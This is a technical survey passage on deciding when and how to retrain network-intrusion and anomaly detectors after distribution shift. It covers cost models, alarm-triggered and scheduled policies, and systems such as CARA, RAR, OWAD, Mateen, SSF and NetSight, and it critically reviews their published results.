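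A real shift does not always justify updating the detector. A browser update may raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1% for a week, until another update reverses it, and retraining would take more effort than it saved. If the rate triples instead, a good new model would be well worth having, but a replacement trained on three days of holiday traffic may be worse than the old model.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues measured how well a shift test's score predicts the value of an update. At 250 alarms in simulated streams of network traffic, they compared the challenger's accuracy with the incumbent's over the next five windows. The challenger's advantage had almost no correlation with the shift score (−0.01 to 0.05, depending on the dataset). It correlated strongly with the incumbent's accuracy over the previous five windows (−0.67 to −0.70), so updates helped most when the incumbent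 had been doing badly. This is partly because a model that has lost a lot of accuracy leaves more room for improvement. The shift scores had also all passed the alarm level, which narrows their range and can weaken their correlation with the advantage. Still, an operator with some recent labels would do better to look at the incumbent's errors than at the size of the shift.

### Scheduled or alarm-triggered retraining

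The simplest policy skips the shift test and retrains at fixed intervals. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru et al., 2023), an early study of anomaly detectors in IT operations, calls this "blind" retraining, and retraining after an alarm "informed". It also compares training on the full history with training on only the newest data.

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) compared two retraining policies on 13 labelled data streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensor readings. Eight streams were unmodified real data, and the other five were real data with an inserted shift or fault. One policy retrained a decision tree every 2,700 items, and the other retrained it whenever ADWIN detected a change in its error rate. The score was the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for each retrain, equal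 to that for one wrong prediction.

Scheduled retraining scored higher on seven streams and alarm-triggered retraining on six. The schedule did best on the insect streams, where it led by 7,000 to 25,500 correct predictions. Two of those streams change almost continuously. On a stream of poker hands with no known shift, the schedule retrained 379 times without any gain in accuracy, while the alarm-triggered policy never retrained.

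Waiting for alarms doesn't always mean retraining less often. In one forest-cover stream, the alarm-triggered policy retrained 158 times before the inserted shift, and the schedule 134 times. (The original data also contain natural shifts, so some of these alarms may have been correct.)

A policy that relies on alarms can also retrain too rarely. In a comparison on three network datasets, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues used ADWIN with its default settings and only eight labels per window. It raised so few alarms that updating gained 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on one dataset and nothing on the other two. With a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as the trigger, the gains were 9.4, 4.1 and 2.5 points. It seems sensible to retrain on alarms but also set a maximum interval between updates, which limits how long a missed shift can degrade the detector.

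### A break-even example

Retraining pays if the errors it prevents cost more than the retraining does. If each error costs $e$, retraining costs $c$, and the new model would lower the error rate by $\Delta$ over the next $N$ items, the condition is

$$e\,N\,\Delta > c.$$

For example, suppose an office network has 20,000 normal connections a day, and a shift has raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%, adding 100 false positives a day. An analyst needs one minute to dismiss each, and an update takes 25 hours (1,500 minutes) of staff time, mostly to confirm that the training data are normal. If the new model removes all the extra false positives, the update breaks even after 15 days. The office loses a net 500 minutes if another shift makes the new model obsolete after 10 days, but saves a net 4,500 minutes if the model lasts 60 days.

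The result is sensitive to the assumptions. A new model that removes only 60 of the 100 extra false positives takes 25 days to break even. But if the old model also misses one more attack a month, and each missed attack causes 40 hours of work, the daily loss rises to 180 minutes and the new model breaks even in about 8 days. The time analysts have already spent dismissing false positives doesn't count, because no update can recover it.

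Fernández-Barrios and colleagues point out that the training hours are already spent once the challenger exists, so the decision to deploy it should count only the hours that deployment takes. If deployment takes 2 of the 25 hours and the model will run for 60 days, or 1.2 million connections, the update is worth starting when it is expected to lower the error rate by at least 0.125 percentage points. Once the challenger is finished, an improvement of 0.01 points is enough to justify deploying it.

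For steady change, the same costs give a retraining schedule. If the extra false positives grow by $g$ minutes of work per day since the last update, retraining every $k$ days costs an average of

$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{gk}{2}$$

minutes a day, which is lowest at $k = \sqrt{2c/g}$. With $c$ = 1,500 and $g$ = 3, that is about every 32 days, at 95 minutes a day. Retraining weekly would cost 225 minutes a day and retraining every 90 days 152.

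The hardest quantity to estimate is how long the benefit of an update will last. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that retrained on an alarm only if the estimated loss of accuracy, multiplied by the average interval between past alarms, exceeded the cost of retraining. When that cost was set equal to that of 1,000 errors, the policy almost stopped retraining on two forest-cover streams, and accuracy fell to 43% on one and 25% on the other. Frequent alarms shortened the average interval and so lowered the estimated benefit of each update, but without an update the loss continues past the next alarm.

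### Staleness cost

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, estimate the loss from keeping an old model, taking into account which items the model actually has to judge. If a detector has started to make mistakes on video calls, that matters little on a network with hardly any. For an unlabelled item $q$, a recent labelled sample $D$ and a model $M$, they compute

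$$\psi(q, D, M) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathrm{sim}(q,x)\,\ell(M,x,y),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}(q,x)$ is the similarity between two items and $\ell$ is 1 if the model gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise. If the model is wrong on 10 of 100 labelled connections, an item with a similarity of 0.9 to those ten, and none to the rest, gets a value of 0.09. An item with a similarity of 0.05 gets 0.005.

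The staleness cost adds up these values for all the current items, then subtracts the total that the same items would get with the model's training data in place of $D$. The subtraction is meant to exclude difficulty that retraining can't fix, for example when traffic moves towards a kind of connection on which the model always made mistakes. But models usually make fewer mistakes on their own training data than on new data, so the subtraction probably removes too little, and the staleness cost could be positive even when nothing has changed.

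CARA measures the cost of retraining and the cost of keeping a stale model in the same unit, the number of wrong predictions. It has three versions, which retrain when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, when the total staleness cost since the last update passes a threshold, or at fixed intervals. Each version chooses its threshold or interval by minimising the total cost on the first quarter of the data stream.

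The table shows how far each policy's total cost exceeded the lowest possible cost in hindsight on three real datasets, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

| Policy | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARA, current staleness | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, total staleness | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| CARA, fixed intervals | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
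| Retrain on ADWIN alarms | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| Retrain on DDM alarms | 157% | 100% | 57% |

Never retraining cost far less than retraining in response to alarms on electricity price data. Retraining at tuned fixed intervals did as well as the best method on flight delay data but much worse on the electricity data.

The costs in the table favour CARA over ADWIN and DDM because they include the staleness cost that CARA is designed to minimise. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis write in their abstract that CARA was also more accurate than the alarm-triggered policies on real data, but their averages don't support this. The first version of CARA was 68%, 60% and 66% accurate on the three datasets, compared with 72%, 62% and 80% for ADWIN. On electricity prices, it retrained about 2 times and ADWIN 20 times. CARA can therefore save a lot of retraining for a modest loss of accuracy, although the loss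 on forest cover was large.

### Forecasting future performance

Staleness describes the present, but the value of an update depends on how both the old and the new model will perform later. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast this directly. They divide time into $T$ periods and write the total cost of a retraining schedule, up to a constant factor, as

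$$rK + \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_{m(t),\,t}.$$

$K$ is the number of retrains, and $E_{m(t),t}$ is the error rate, in period $t$, of the model last trained in period $m(t)$. The ratio $r$ is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every item in a period wrong.

The number of worthwhile retrains also has a proven upper limit. If making the training data one period fresher never changes the error rate by more than $L$, the best schedule has at most $T - \sqrt{r/L}$ retrains. With $T$ = 8 periods, $r$ = 0.1 and $L$ = 0.01, the limit is four.

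A more practical rule is that evenly spaced retrains should be at least $\sqrt{r/L}$ periods apart, which here means four periods. Suppose a retrain replaces a model that is $a$ periods old, and the new model stays in use for $b$ periods. Skipping that retrain would save $r$ and add at most $abL$ in errors, so the retrain can be worthwhile only if $abL \ge r$. Even spacing makes $a = b$, which gives the rule.

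The method uses a record of how past models performed in later periods to decide when to retrain. A linear regression predicts any model's error rate in any future period from when the model was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two, and some measures of distribution shift. The method turns each prediction into a probability distribution and uses the distributions to estimate the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. It then compares the 95th percentiles of the two costs, rather than their averages, to guard against uncertain forecasts. The main experiments used a history of only about seven periods.

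The method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets over a range of retraining costs, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh. Most of the differences were small. The results on electricity prices for a low and a high retraining cost were as follows:

| Policy | Retrains, $r$ = 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrains, $r$ = 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
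| Retrain on ADWIN alarms (5% level) | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
| CARA, current staleness | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0.0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| Forecast | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0.0 | 66% | 2.68 |

The alarm-triggered policy can't take the cost of retraining into account, so it retrained equally often whether that cost was high or low. The forecast-based policy almost matched the ideal schedule when the cost was high, but retrained less than half as often as the ideal schedule when it was low. The reported costs correspond to about eight periods. If retraining in every period had reached the ideal schedule's 83% accuracy, it would have cost about 2.16, less than the forecast-based policy's 2.24.

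The "low" retraining cost in this experiment, $r$ = 0.1, is high for many detectors, because it makes one retrain cost as much as getting a tenth of a period's items wrong. In the office example, with 30-day periods, $r$ is 1,500/600,000, or 0.0025. A sophisticated forecast probably adds little when $r$ is that small, and the method also needs labels to measure how past models performed.

### Retrain, alert or roll back

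An operator who receives an alarm can also ask a person to investigate, or return to an earlier model if an update goes wrong. Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR), the system that Sadeghian and colleagues built, combines these responses. After an alarm, it retrains only if the situation passes three gates:

1. **Shift.** A test such as ADWIN has detected a change and estimated when it began.
2. **Labels.** At least 70% of a training window of 2,700 items, starting at the estimated time of the shift, have labels.
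3. **Lost accuracy.** The incumbent's accuracy on its latest 500 labelled items is at least 5 percentage points below its accuracy before the shift.

The reference period for the third gate ends 200 items before the estimated start of the shift. Without this gap, the period could include items from after the shift, which would understate the loss. If the test detects a shift but the second or third gate fails, RAR alerts a person and keeps the incumbent in service. It can still retrain later if the missing labels arrive.

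A new model then goes through a trial deployment, which software engineers call a canary release. The challenger first handles 20% of incoming items until 300 of them have labels. It then handles all items until another 600 have labels, while the incumbent scores the same items in the background. To decide between them, RAR looks only at items that exactly one model got right. If the challenger alone was right on $n_1$ items and the incumbent alone on $n_2$, the challenger stays in service if

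$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{\sqrt{n_1 + n_2}} \ge 1.$$

With 60 items against 45, the value is 1.46 and RAR keeps the challenger. With 50 against 45, it is 0.51 and RAR returns to the incumbent. This standard of evidence is weak, because a challenger no better than the incumbent would pass about 16% of the time.

RAR rolls back during the trial if the challenger is clearly less accurate than the incumbent, or does worse than always guessing the most common class. It also rolls back if the inputs look corrupted, for example because a sensor is stuck at one value. Disagreement between the two models is not enough to justify a rollback, because after a complete concept change a correct challenger would disagree with the incumbent on nearly every item.

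After a rollback for poor accuracy, RAR waits 1,500 items before retraining, unless the deployed model's accuracy falls sharply. After a rollback for corrupted inputs, it waits up to 5,000 items but can resume retraining sooner if 200 items in a row look clean. On a stream designed to test this rule, ending the wait early raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points compared with a fixed wait of 5,000 items.

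With labels arriving 800 items late, a complete update finishes about 6,400 items after the shift starts. If the next shift comes sooner, the new model may be out of date before its trial ends.

### RAR on 13 streams

RAR was sometimes worse than simpler policies, although Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted that it would always be at least as good. When one retrain counted as much as one error, RAR beat alarm-triggered retraining on only three of the 13 streams and was not the best policy on any of them. Among the six policies, the average rank across streams was 1.8 for scheduled retraining, 2.2 for alarm-triggered retraining and 3.7 for RAR, although RAR's rank did not differ significantly from that of any other policy.

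RAR did better when retraining was more expensive. On four streams, it beat scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and never retraining at the same time, within a certain range of costs. The lower ends of these ranges were between 41 and 237 errors per retrain, and the upper ends between 961 and 1,984. Below the range, frequent retraining did better, and above it, never retraining did. On four other streams no such range existed, and on the remaining five the results were unclear. (Twelve of the 13 streams come from just five datasets, so the evidence is thinner than it looks.)

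The gates did prevent many retrains. Before the inserted shift or fault in each of five streams, RAR retrained between one eighth and one third as often as the alarm-triggered policy. On one electricity stream, RAR retrained twice and the alarm-triggered policy retrained 17 times. Some of these retrains may have been responses to natural shifts, so the counts are upper limits on needless retrains. When a retrain counted as one error, the lowest penalty used, RAR still scored worse than alarm-triggered retraining on four of these five streams.

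The trial deployment usually lowered the score when retraining took few resources. Removing it from RAR raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on the poker hands. RAR can only roll back during a trial, so removing the trial also removed rollback. Adding the same trial to plain alarm-triggered retraining lowered the score on 11 streams. In that setup, the trial rejected about 57 challengers per run on the forest-cover streams, many of which would have helped. The trial could improve results overall when retraining takes more resources, because RAR retrains more often without it.

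Rollback did not help even on a stream designed to show its value. Sadeghian and colleagues corrupted flight records subtly enough to get past the input checks, so that only the trial could catch a model trained on them. RAR rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but it still made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than alarm-triggered retraining, which had no protection.

### Preprocessing and training data

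A challenger can fail a comparison because it was trained under worse conditions than the incumbent. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues studied this with classifiers that separate attacks from normal connections. In their first experiments, the incumbent was trained on 2,000 connections per class and each challenger on 512. The challengers also used preprocessing fitted to the incumbent's data.

Preprocessing fitted to old data can distort new data. If connections used to average 500 bytes with a standard deviation of 100, the usual scaling subtracts 500 and divides by 100. If connections now average 5,000 bytes with a standard deviation of 2,000, the scaled values have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 1, and this one feature can dominate the distances between connections.

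The table shows how much deploying every challenger changed balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on attacks and on normal connections), in percentage points, compared with never updating. All challengers trained on 512 connections per class. In the streams without a shift, updates came at random times, which is similar to acting on false alarms.

| Dataset | Shift, old preprocessing | Shift, own preprocessing | No shift, old preprocessing | No shift, own preprocessing |
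| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CICIDS2017 (port scans) | +6.3 | +7.2 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| UNSW-NB15 (reconnaissance) | +1.4 | +2.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| ToN-IoT (scanning) | −5.0 | +1.0 | −5.9 | −0.4 |

On ToN-IoT, updating after a real shift appeared to do serious harm, but it helped once each challenger had its own preprocessing. Updating when there was no shift still did some harm on all three datasets.

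That remaining harm came from the smaller training sets. In a new set of runs without a shift, challengers trained on 512 connections per class lowered balanced accuracy by 1.7, 0.7 and 0.2 points. With 2,000 per class, the changes were +0.2, 0.0 and 0.0. This is expected, because a challenger trained on that many connections is essentially a second copy of the incumbent trained on a fresh sample. A false alarm then wastes the work of an update but does not, on average, make the detector worse.

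Larger training sets also helped after real shifts. Going from 512 to 2,000 connections per class raised balanced accuracy by 0.5 points on CICIDS2017, 1.7 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.4 on ToN-IoT. These gains come from a repeat of the experiment that kept identical records from appearing in both the training and evaluation data; the original gains were 0.8, 1.7 and 1.0 points. Most of the improvement came from fewer false positives. On UNSW-NB15 the false-positive rate fell from 31.2% to 27.5%, which is still far too high for practical use.

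Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also tried checking each challenger on 32 labelled connections and deploying it only if it did better than the incumbent. Without a shift, this check prevented most of the harm from the small training sets. With 2,000 training connections per class, it gave no significant benefit, with or without a shift, and on one dataset with a shift it did slightly worse than always deploying. A sample of 32 is too small to detect modest differences. If two equally good models disagree on 10% of connections, the difference in their measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, several times the gains the check needs to detect.

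The check has the advantage of needing only 32 labels, while the larger training set needs 2,976 more labels for every challenger.

### Thirteen replays of real traffic

The streams in those experiments mixed old and new traffic in proportions the researchers chose. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues instead replayed real traffic in its true order, and always deploying never did worse overall than never updating. The table gives the results for seven of the 13 replays, with the gain in balanced accuracy over never updating in the last two columns.

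| Replay | Balanced accuracy without updates | Always deploy | Deploy only if better on a small labelled sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CICIDS2017, Tuesday, then Wednesday to Friday | 59.0% | +14.8 | +11.5 |
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday, then Friday | 51.8% | +35.3 | +28.8 |
| CICIDS2017, Thursday, then Friday | 49.0% | +36.1 | +26.5 |
| CICIDS2017, within Wednesday | 84.7% | +6.5 | +5.8 |
| CICIDS2017, within Thursday | 48.3% | +0.9 | +0.4 |
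| UNSW-NB15, trained on the first 20% | 82.9% | +8.4 | +11.1 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on the first 40% | 84.2% | +7.6 | +9.0 |

In most of the CICIDS2017 replays, the incumbent did little better than guessing because the later traffic contained new kinds of attack. Almost any new model would have helped, so delaying or rejecting updates hurt detection. A much stricter check, which limits the chance of ever accepting a worse model on its test samples, achieved at most 9% of the gain from always deploying in the five CICIDS2017 replays. On UNSW-NB15, where the incumbent still worked fairly well, the simple check did better than always deploying.

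The replays test updating under favourable conditions, because the new models learned from labelled examples of the new attacks, which a detector trained only on normal data would not use. ToN-IoT, the dataset on which updates had appeared most harmful, could not be replayed in order because it has no timestamps.

### When to act on every alarm

Both studies suggest that acting on every alarm is difficult to improve on when retraining takes few resources and the challenger has enough good training data. Under those conditions, false alarms did little damage, and the extra checks either rejected useful updates or made no difference. RAR's second gate lets it train as soon as 70% of the training window has labels, so it often trained challengers on about 1,900 items, while the simpler policies used 2,700. Sadeghian and colleagues identify this as one cause of RAR's low accuracy on the flight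 data. An operator with limited labels may therefore gain more by using them to train the challenger than to test it.

This advice changes when retraining is expensive. When each retrain was counted as equal to 100 errors, RAR had a higher average score than alarm-triggered retraining on five of the 13 streams. When retraining is expensive, it is therefore worth estimating beforehand whether an update would prevent enough errors to justify the expense. The estimate should use the deployed model's recent errors wherever labels allow, as in the tests for rising error described earlier.

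Neither study supports automatic retraining on unchecked traffic. Both used classifiers with correct labels, and neither included an attacker who tried to influence the training data. If attacks labelled as normal enter the training data, a comparison on data with the same wrong labels would favour the contaminated challenger.

Keeping the previous model in case an update goes wrong requires only storage and a way to switch back, and it doesn't delay good updates. RAR's poor results with rollback aren't evidence against it, because RAR no longer keeps the old model as a fallback once a challenger has passed its trial.

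## Updating when few samples can be labelled

Tens of thousands of items may arrive between two updates, and an analyst may have time to label only a few hundred. The operator has to choose which ones to label, then train the model on them without making it worse at what it still gets right. Han and colleagues built an early complete system for this, OWAD (Open-World Anomaly Detection), for detectors trained only on normal data.

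OWAD calibrates the anomaly scores, tests them for a shift, selects a small set of items that accounts for the shift, and updates the model. Just before the update, an analyst labels the selected new items and removes any anomalies. Until then, the new data can contain attacks.

### Calibrating the scores

Raw anomaly scores often crowd into a small part of their range. If every output lies between 0.9 and 1, a histogram with five equal bins from 0 to 1 has everything in the top bin and can't register a change. OWAD therefore replaces each score $s$ with the share of old normal items that score no higher:

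$$C(s) = \frac{\#\{j : s_j \le s\}}{n},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores of the old normal items. It fits a rising curve to these values by least squares (isotonic regression) and clips the result to between 0 and 1. This requires no examples of anomalies.

The calibrated score is a rank, although Han and colleagues describe it as a probability. A score of 0.99 means that an item scores higher than about 99% of old normal items. When attacks are rare, most items above that level are still normal.

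OWAD then compares the old and new histograms using a permutation test on their Kullback–Leibler divergence, with five bins and α = 5%. Calibration helps this test because it puts about a fifth of the old items in each bin. Calibration would make almost no difference to a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which depends only on the order of the scores.

The test detected the shift in both datasets only with calibrated scores. Calibration lowered the p-value from 0.13 to 0.00 for network traffic from 2011 and 2012, and from 0.06 to 0.00 for two periods of supercomputer logs. Three other ways of fitting the curve also detected the shift in the network traffic but missed the one in the logs, where their p-values were about 0.7.

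Two shifts are too few to estimate how often the test is wrong. The check for false alarms was also too easy to pass, because it compared one period's data with a subsample of the same data, and samples that share items differ less than independent ones. In the main experiments, the first reference window was the model's training data, which can cause a false alarm by itself.

### Selecting items that account for the shift

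After an alarm, OWAD looks for a mixture of old and new items whose scores match the new distribution. The old items already have labels, so it tries to keep as many of them as possible and add few new ones. Suppose there are 100 old and 100 new items:

| Calibrated score | Old items | New items | Old items kept | New items to label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
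| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.8–1 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Together, the 90 old items and 10 new items have exactly the new distribution of scores, so the analyst labels only the 10 new ones instead of all 100. If all 10 are attacks, there is no new normal behaviour to learn and the operator can stop.

To find such a mixture, OWAD gives every item a weight $m$ between 0 (leave out) and 1 (select) and adjusts the weights to minimise

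$$L_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{lab}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{det}}.$$

With $H$ for a histogram of 100 bins, the three terms are

$$L_{\text{acc}} = \mathrm{KL}(H_{\text{new}} \,\|\, H_{\text{selected}}), \qquad L_{\text{lab}} = \frac{\lVert (1 - m_{\text{old}},\; m_{\text{new}}) \rVert}{N_{\text{old}} + N_{\text{new}}},$$

$$L_{\text{det}} = -\,\mathrm{mean}\,[\,m \ln m + (1-m)\ln(1-m)\,].$$

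$L_{\text{acc}}$ is the mismatch between the two distributions. $L_{\text{lab}}$ penalises dropping old items and adding new ones. $L_{\text{det}}$ is largest when the weights are near 0.5, so minimising it pushes them towards 0 or 1. The published formula lacks a minus sign and, as printed, would have the opposite effect. OWAD also selects every new item whose score lies outside the old range, so a burst of extreme attacks could give the analyst far more to label.

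The selection uses only scores. In the example, any ten of the 30 new items in the top bin would fit equally well, even if all ten were the same kind of connection and the other 20 were something else.

### Updating without forgetting

A neural network that trains on a few new items can lose much of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. OWAD counters this by making some parameters harder to change than others. With $\theta_i$ for a parameter's old value and $\theta_i^*$ for its new one, the training minimises

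$$L(\theta^*) + \lambda_3 \sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i^* - \theta_i)^2,$$

where $L$ is the detector's ordinary training loss. The importance of each parameter is

$$\Omega_i = \mathop{\mathrm{mean}}_{x \,\in\, \text{old}} \left[ m_x \left( \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 \right],$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the squared length of the model's output for $x$. A parameter is important if a small change in it would greatly alter the outputs for old items. Moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the sum if its importance is 4, and 0.0001 if its importance is 0.01.

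The factor $m_x$ is the weight from the selection step. Old items that no longer fit the new distribution have low weights, so they constrain the parameters only weakly. An earlier method, UNLEARN, protected old knowledge whether or not it was still valid. After the update, the next reference window consists of the old items that OWAD kept and the new ones that the analyst confirmed as normal.

### What OWAD actually measures

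Han and colleagues want to detect changes in $p(y \mid x)$, the correct label for a given input, because they think that changes in $p(x)$ alone do no harm. They can't observe $p(y \mid x)$ without labels, so their method, OWAD, tests the distribution of the model's scores instead. But the scores are computed from the inputs, so they can't reveal a change in the labels alone. OWAD therefore detects changes in $p(x)$, which Han and colleagues consider harmless on their own.

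OWAD's premise has a further problem. The definition covers only normal data, and every normal item has the label "normal", so $p(y \mid x)$ cannot change within those data. Normal data can still change in which inputs occur and how often, and that does harm a detector whose scores track rarity. OWAD can work in practice because this part of its premise is wrong.

The confusion does affect how an operator should interpret the selection. In the example above, OWAD drops ten items with the lowest scores only because such items have become less common. Han and colleagues describe the old items that OWAD drops as "no longer normal", but these ten may still be legitimate, and the operator may want to put them back in the training data.

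A change in scores can also be harmless. In the login data described below, most of the change was in the middle of the score range, where it has little effect on which items the detector flags.

### Experiments on traffic, logs and logins

Han and colleagues tested OWAD with three detectors:

- KitNET, a group of autoencoders, on the Kyoto network traffic, with training data from 2007 and new data from 2011 onwards
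- DeepLog, which predicts the next entry in a system log, on 214 days of logs from a supercomputer
- an autoencoder that looks for unusual logins, on 58 days of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory

The log experiment shows the errors most clearly. Each method updated DeepLog once, in the first test period, using labels for up to 30% of the data reserved for updating. The researchers then tested each updated model in that period and the next two.

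| Method | False positives, period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Missed anomalies, period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 2,404 | 903 | 6,585 | 135 | 34 | 39 |
| Retraining | 2,238 | 933 | 6,213 | 233 | 32 | 28 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 701 | 2,519 | 120 | 34 | 35 |

OWAD cut false positives by 38% in the first period and 62% in the third without missing more anomalies. Retraining hardly reduced false positives, and in the first period the retrained model missed 98 more anomalies than the old one did.

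A second comparison separates the effect of the selection from that of the update. The network and login figures are ROC-AUC, while the log figures are F-scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are anomalies with the share of anomalies that the detector flags.

| Method | Network, 2011 | Network, 2013 | Logs, period 1 | Logs, period 3 | Logins, period 1 | Logins, period 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
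| Retraining on items near the threshold | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Retraining on OWAD's selection | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Full OWAD | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Outside the logs, the differences are small. The first-period log scores also don't match the error counts, which imply 0.82 for OWAD instead of 0.89. In a separate test, penalizing changes to important parameters improved the F-score by only about 2%. On the logs, most of OWAD's advantage over retraining therefore probably came from something else, perhaps adjusting the existing model instead of training it again on the combined data.

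The label budgets were not especially small. Han and colleagues judged 10% of the labels enough for the network traffic, 30% for the logs and 5% for the logins. For the network traffic, that meant labelling 5,000 connections, though only once a year. Many log entries were identical, so the 30% came to fewer than 1,000 distinct entries in the first period. With nearly all the labels available, some competing methods outperformed OWAD.

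The experiments also lack an important comparison with a method that labels a random sample. The retraining baseline labelled items close to the detector's threshold.

### The power-grid trial

Han and colleagues also tried OWAD on the control systems of a large Chinese electricity company. They collected logs from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks and reported the number of false positives on three of the devices.

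| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after an update in week 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update made |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

OWAD detected a shift on devices B and C in week 9, and the updates removed 91% of the false positives that the old model produced in week 18 on device B and 97% on device C. The selected log entries helped identify the causes. On device B, the number of users and the use of file transfers had changed a lot. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services started.

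The trial counted only false positives, because nobody had a full list of the real anomalies. A detector that had learned to accept almost everything would also have produced fewer false positives, so the trial can't show whether the updated models still caught attacks.

On device A, false positives rose more than fivefold from week 1 to week 18, but the test detected no shift (p = 0.257). A five-bin histogram is poorly suited to detecting such a rise. If the share of items above the threshold rises from 1% to 3%, the top bin's share grows only from 20% to 21.6%. An operator could also track the number of flags. Even so, 79 false positives may not have justified an update.

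The trial's figure for labelling effort, about 200 log entries in half an hour, also comes from device A, the one that didn't need an update. Han and colleagues don't give a labelling figure for B or C.

### A retest with 1% of the labels

Alotaibi and Maffeis (2024) compared OWAD with their own system, Mateen, and with a detector that never updated. After each alarm, OWAD and Mateen could each label 500 connections from a batch of 50,000. The table gives the F-score as a percentage, averaged over attacks and normal traffic.

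| Dataset | Never updated | OWAD | Mateen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CICIDS2017 | 80.5 | 71.6 | 88.5 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 78.7 | 56.2 | 91.3 |
| Kitsune | 27.7 | 67.2 | 91.6 |
| Kitsune, attacks spread evenly | 27.7 | 81.8 | 87.4 |
| Kitsune, old environment returns | 77.2 | 82.9 | 89.6 |

In the first two datasets, normal traffic changes gradually, and updating the detector with OWAD made it worse than not updating it. Kitsune joins recordings from different environments, so its normal traffic changes abruptly, and OWAD helped a great deal. Alotaibi and Maffeis attribute the damage to the way OWAD discards old items to make room for new ones. This suits a complete change of environment but wastes useful data when most of the old traffic is still normal.

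OWAD's selection step performed much better. When it chose the items for Mateen's update procedure, ROC-AUC was 96.5% on CICIDS2017 and 93.9% on the evenly spread Kitsune data, compared with 96.8% and 94.8% for Mateen's own selection. Choosing the items with the highest anomaly scores gave only 79% on both. Most of those items were attacks, which left few normal items to train on.

Mateen sorts a batch by anomaly score, divides it into small groups, and selects items to label from each group that resemble many others or stand out from the rest. It then updates two models. One trains on all the normal data so far, and the other is a copy that trains only on the new normal items. Mateen also keeps some earlier copies, and the model that does best on the newly labelled sample handles the next batch. An operator who doesn't know whether old data are still valid can use this comparison to choose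 a model, though a sample of 500 labelled items may contain few attacks.

The researchers also changed a random half of the labels to the wrong class, which leaves no information in them. On the evenly spread Kitsune data, both systems still beat the detector that never updated, so much of the gain there must have come from training on recent traffic, whatever its labels. A large gain after an abrupt shift is therefore weak evidence for a particular way of using labels. This does not justify skipping labelling, because an attacker could exploit a system that trains without it.

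### Extensions to supervised intrusion detection

*Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar selection to models that learn from both attacks and normal traffic. Its system, SSF, first finds old items that fit the new distribution, then holds these fixed and chooses new items to fill the gaps they leave. After an alarm, it discards every old item that doesn't fit. If this frees more space than the label budget can fill, the model labels the remaining new items itself.

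Like OWAD, SSF tests the model's outputs and assumes that a change in the inputs does not affect performance. With labels for 1% of new items, its accuracy was 90.5% on the NSL-KDD dataset and 90.3% on UNSW-NB15, compared with 84.5% and 81.8% for a model that never updated. Replacing its sample selection with random sampling lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points, to 87.8% and 86.6%. On NSL-KDD, accuracy was still close to 90% with labels for 0.1% of new items, or five labels per update.

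*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) extends OWAD to supervised learning and attempts to avoid new labels altogether. Its system, NetSight, keeps OWAD's permutation test and selection by weights, but uses the selection to reduce computation rather than labelling. The model labels new items by how closely they resemble its average representation of normal traffic. To limit forgetting, a frozen copy of the old model guides the update so that pairs of items with similar representations in the old model keep similar representations in the new one.

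NetSight's F-score was up to 11.7% higher than OWAD's and up to 7.4% higher than SSF's, although those two had labels for 5% of the new data. Full retraining did better than NetSight. On Kyoto traffic from 2014, every method performed close to chance.

NetSight's second test, which moved from attack data recorded in 2017 to data from 2019, is weak evidence about changes in normal traffic. The 2019 data had so few normal connections that the researchers added computer-generated ones, which made up 98% of the normal connections they used.

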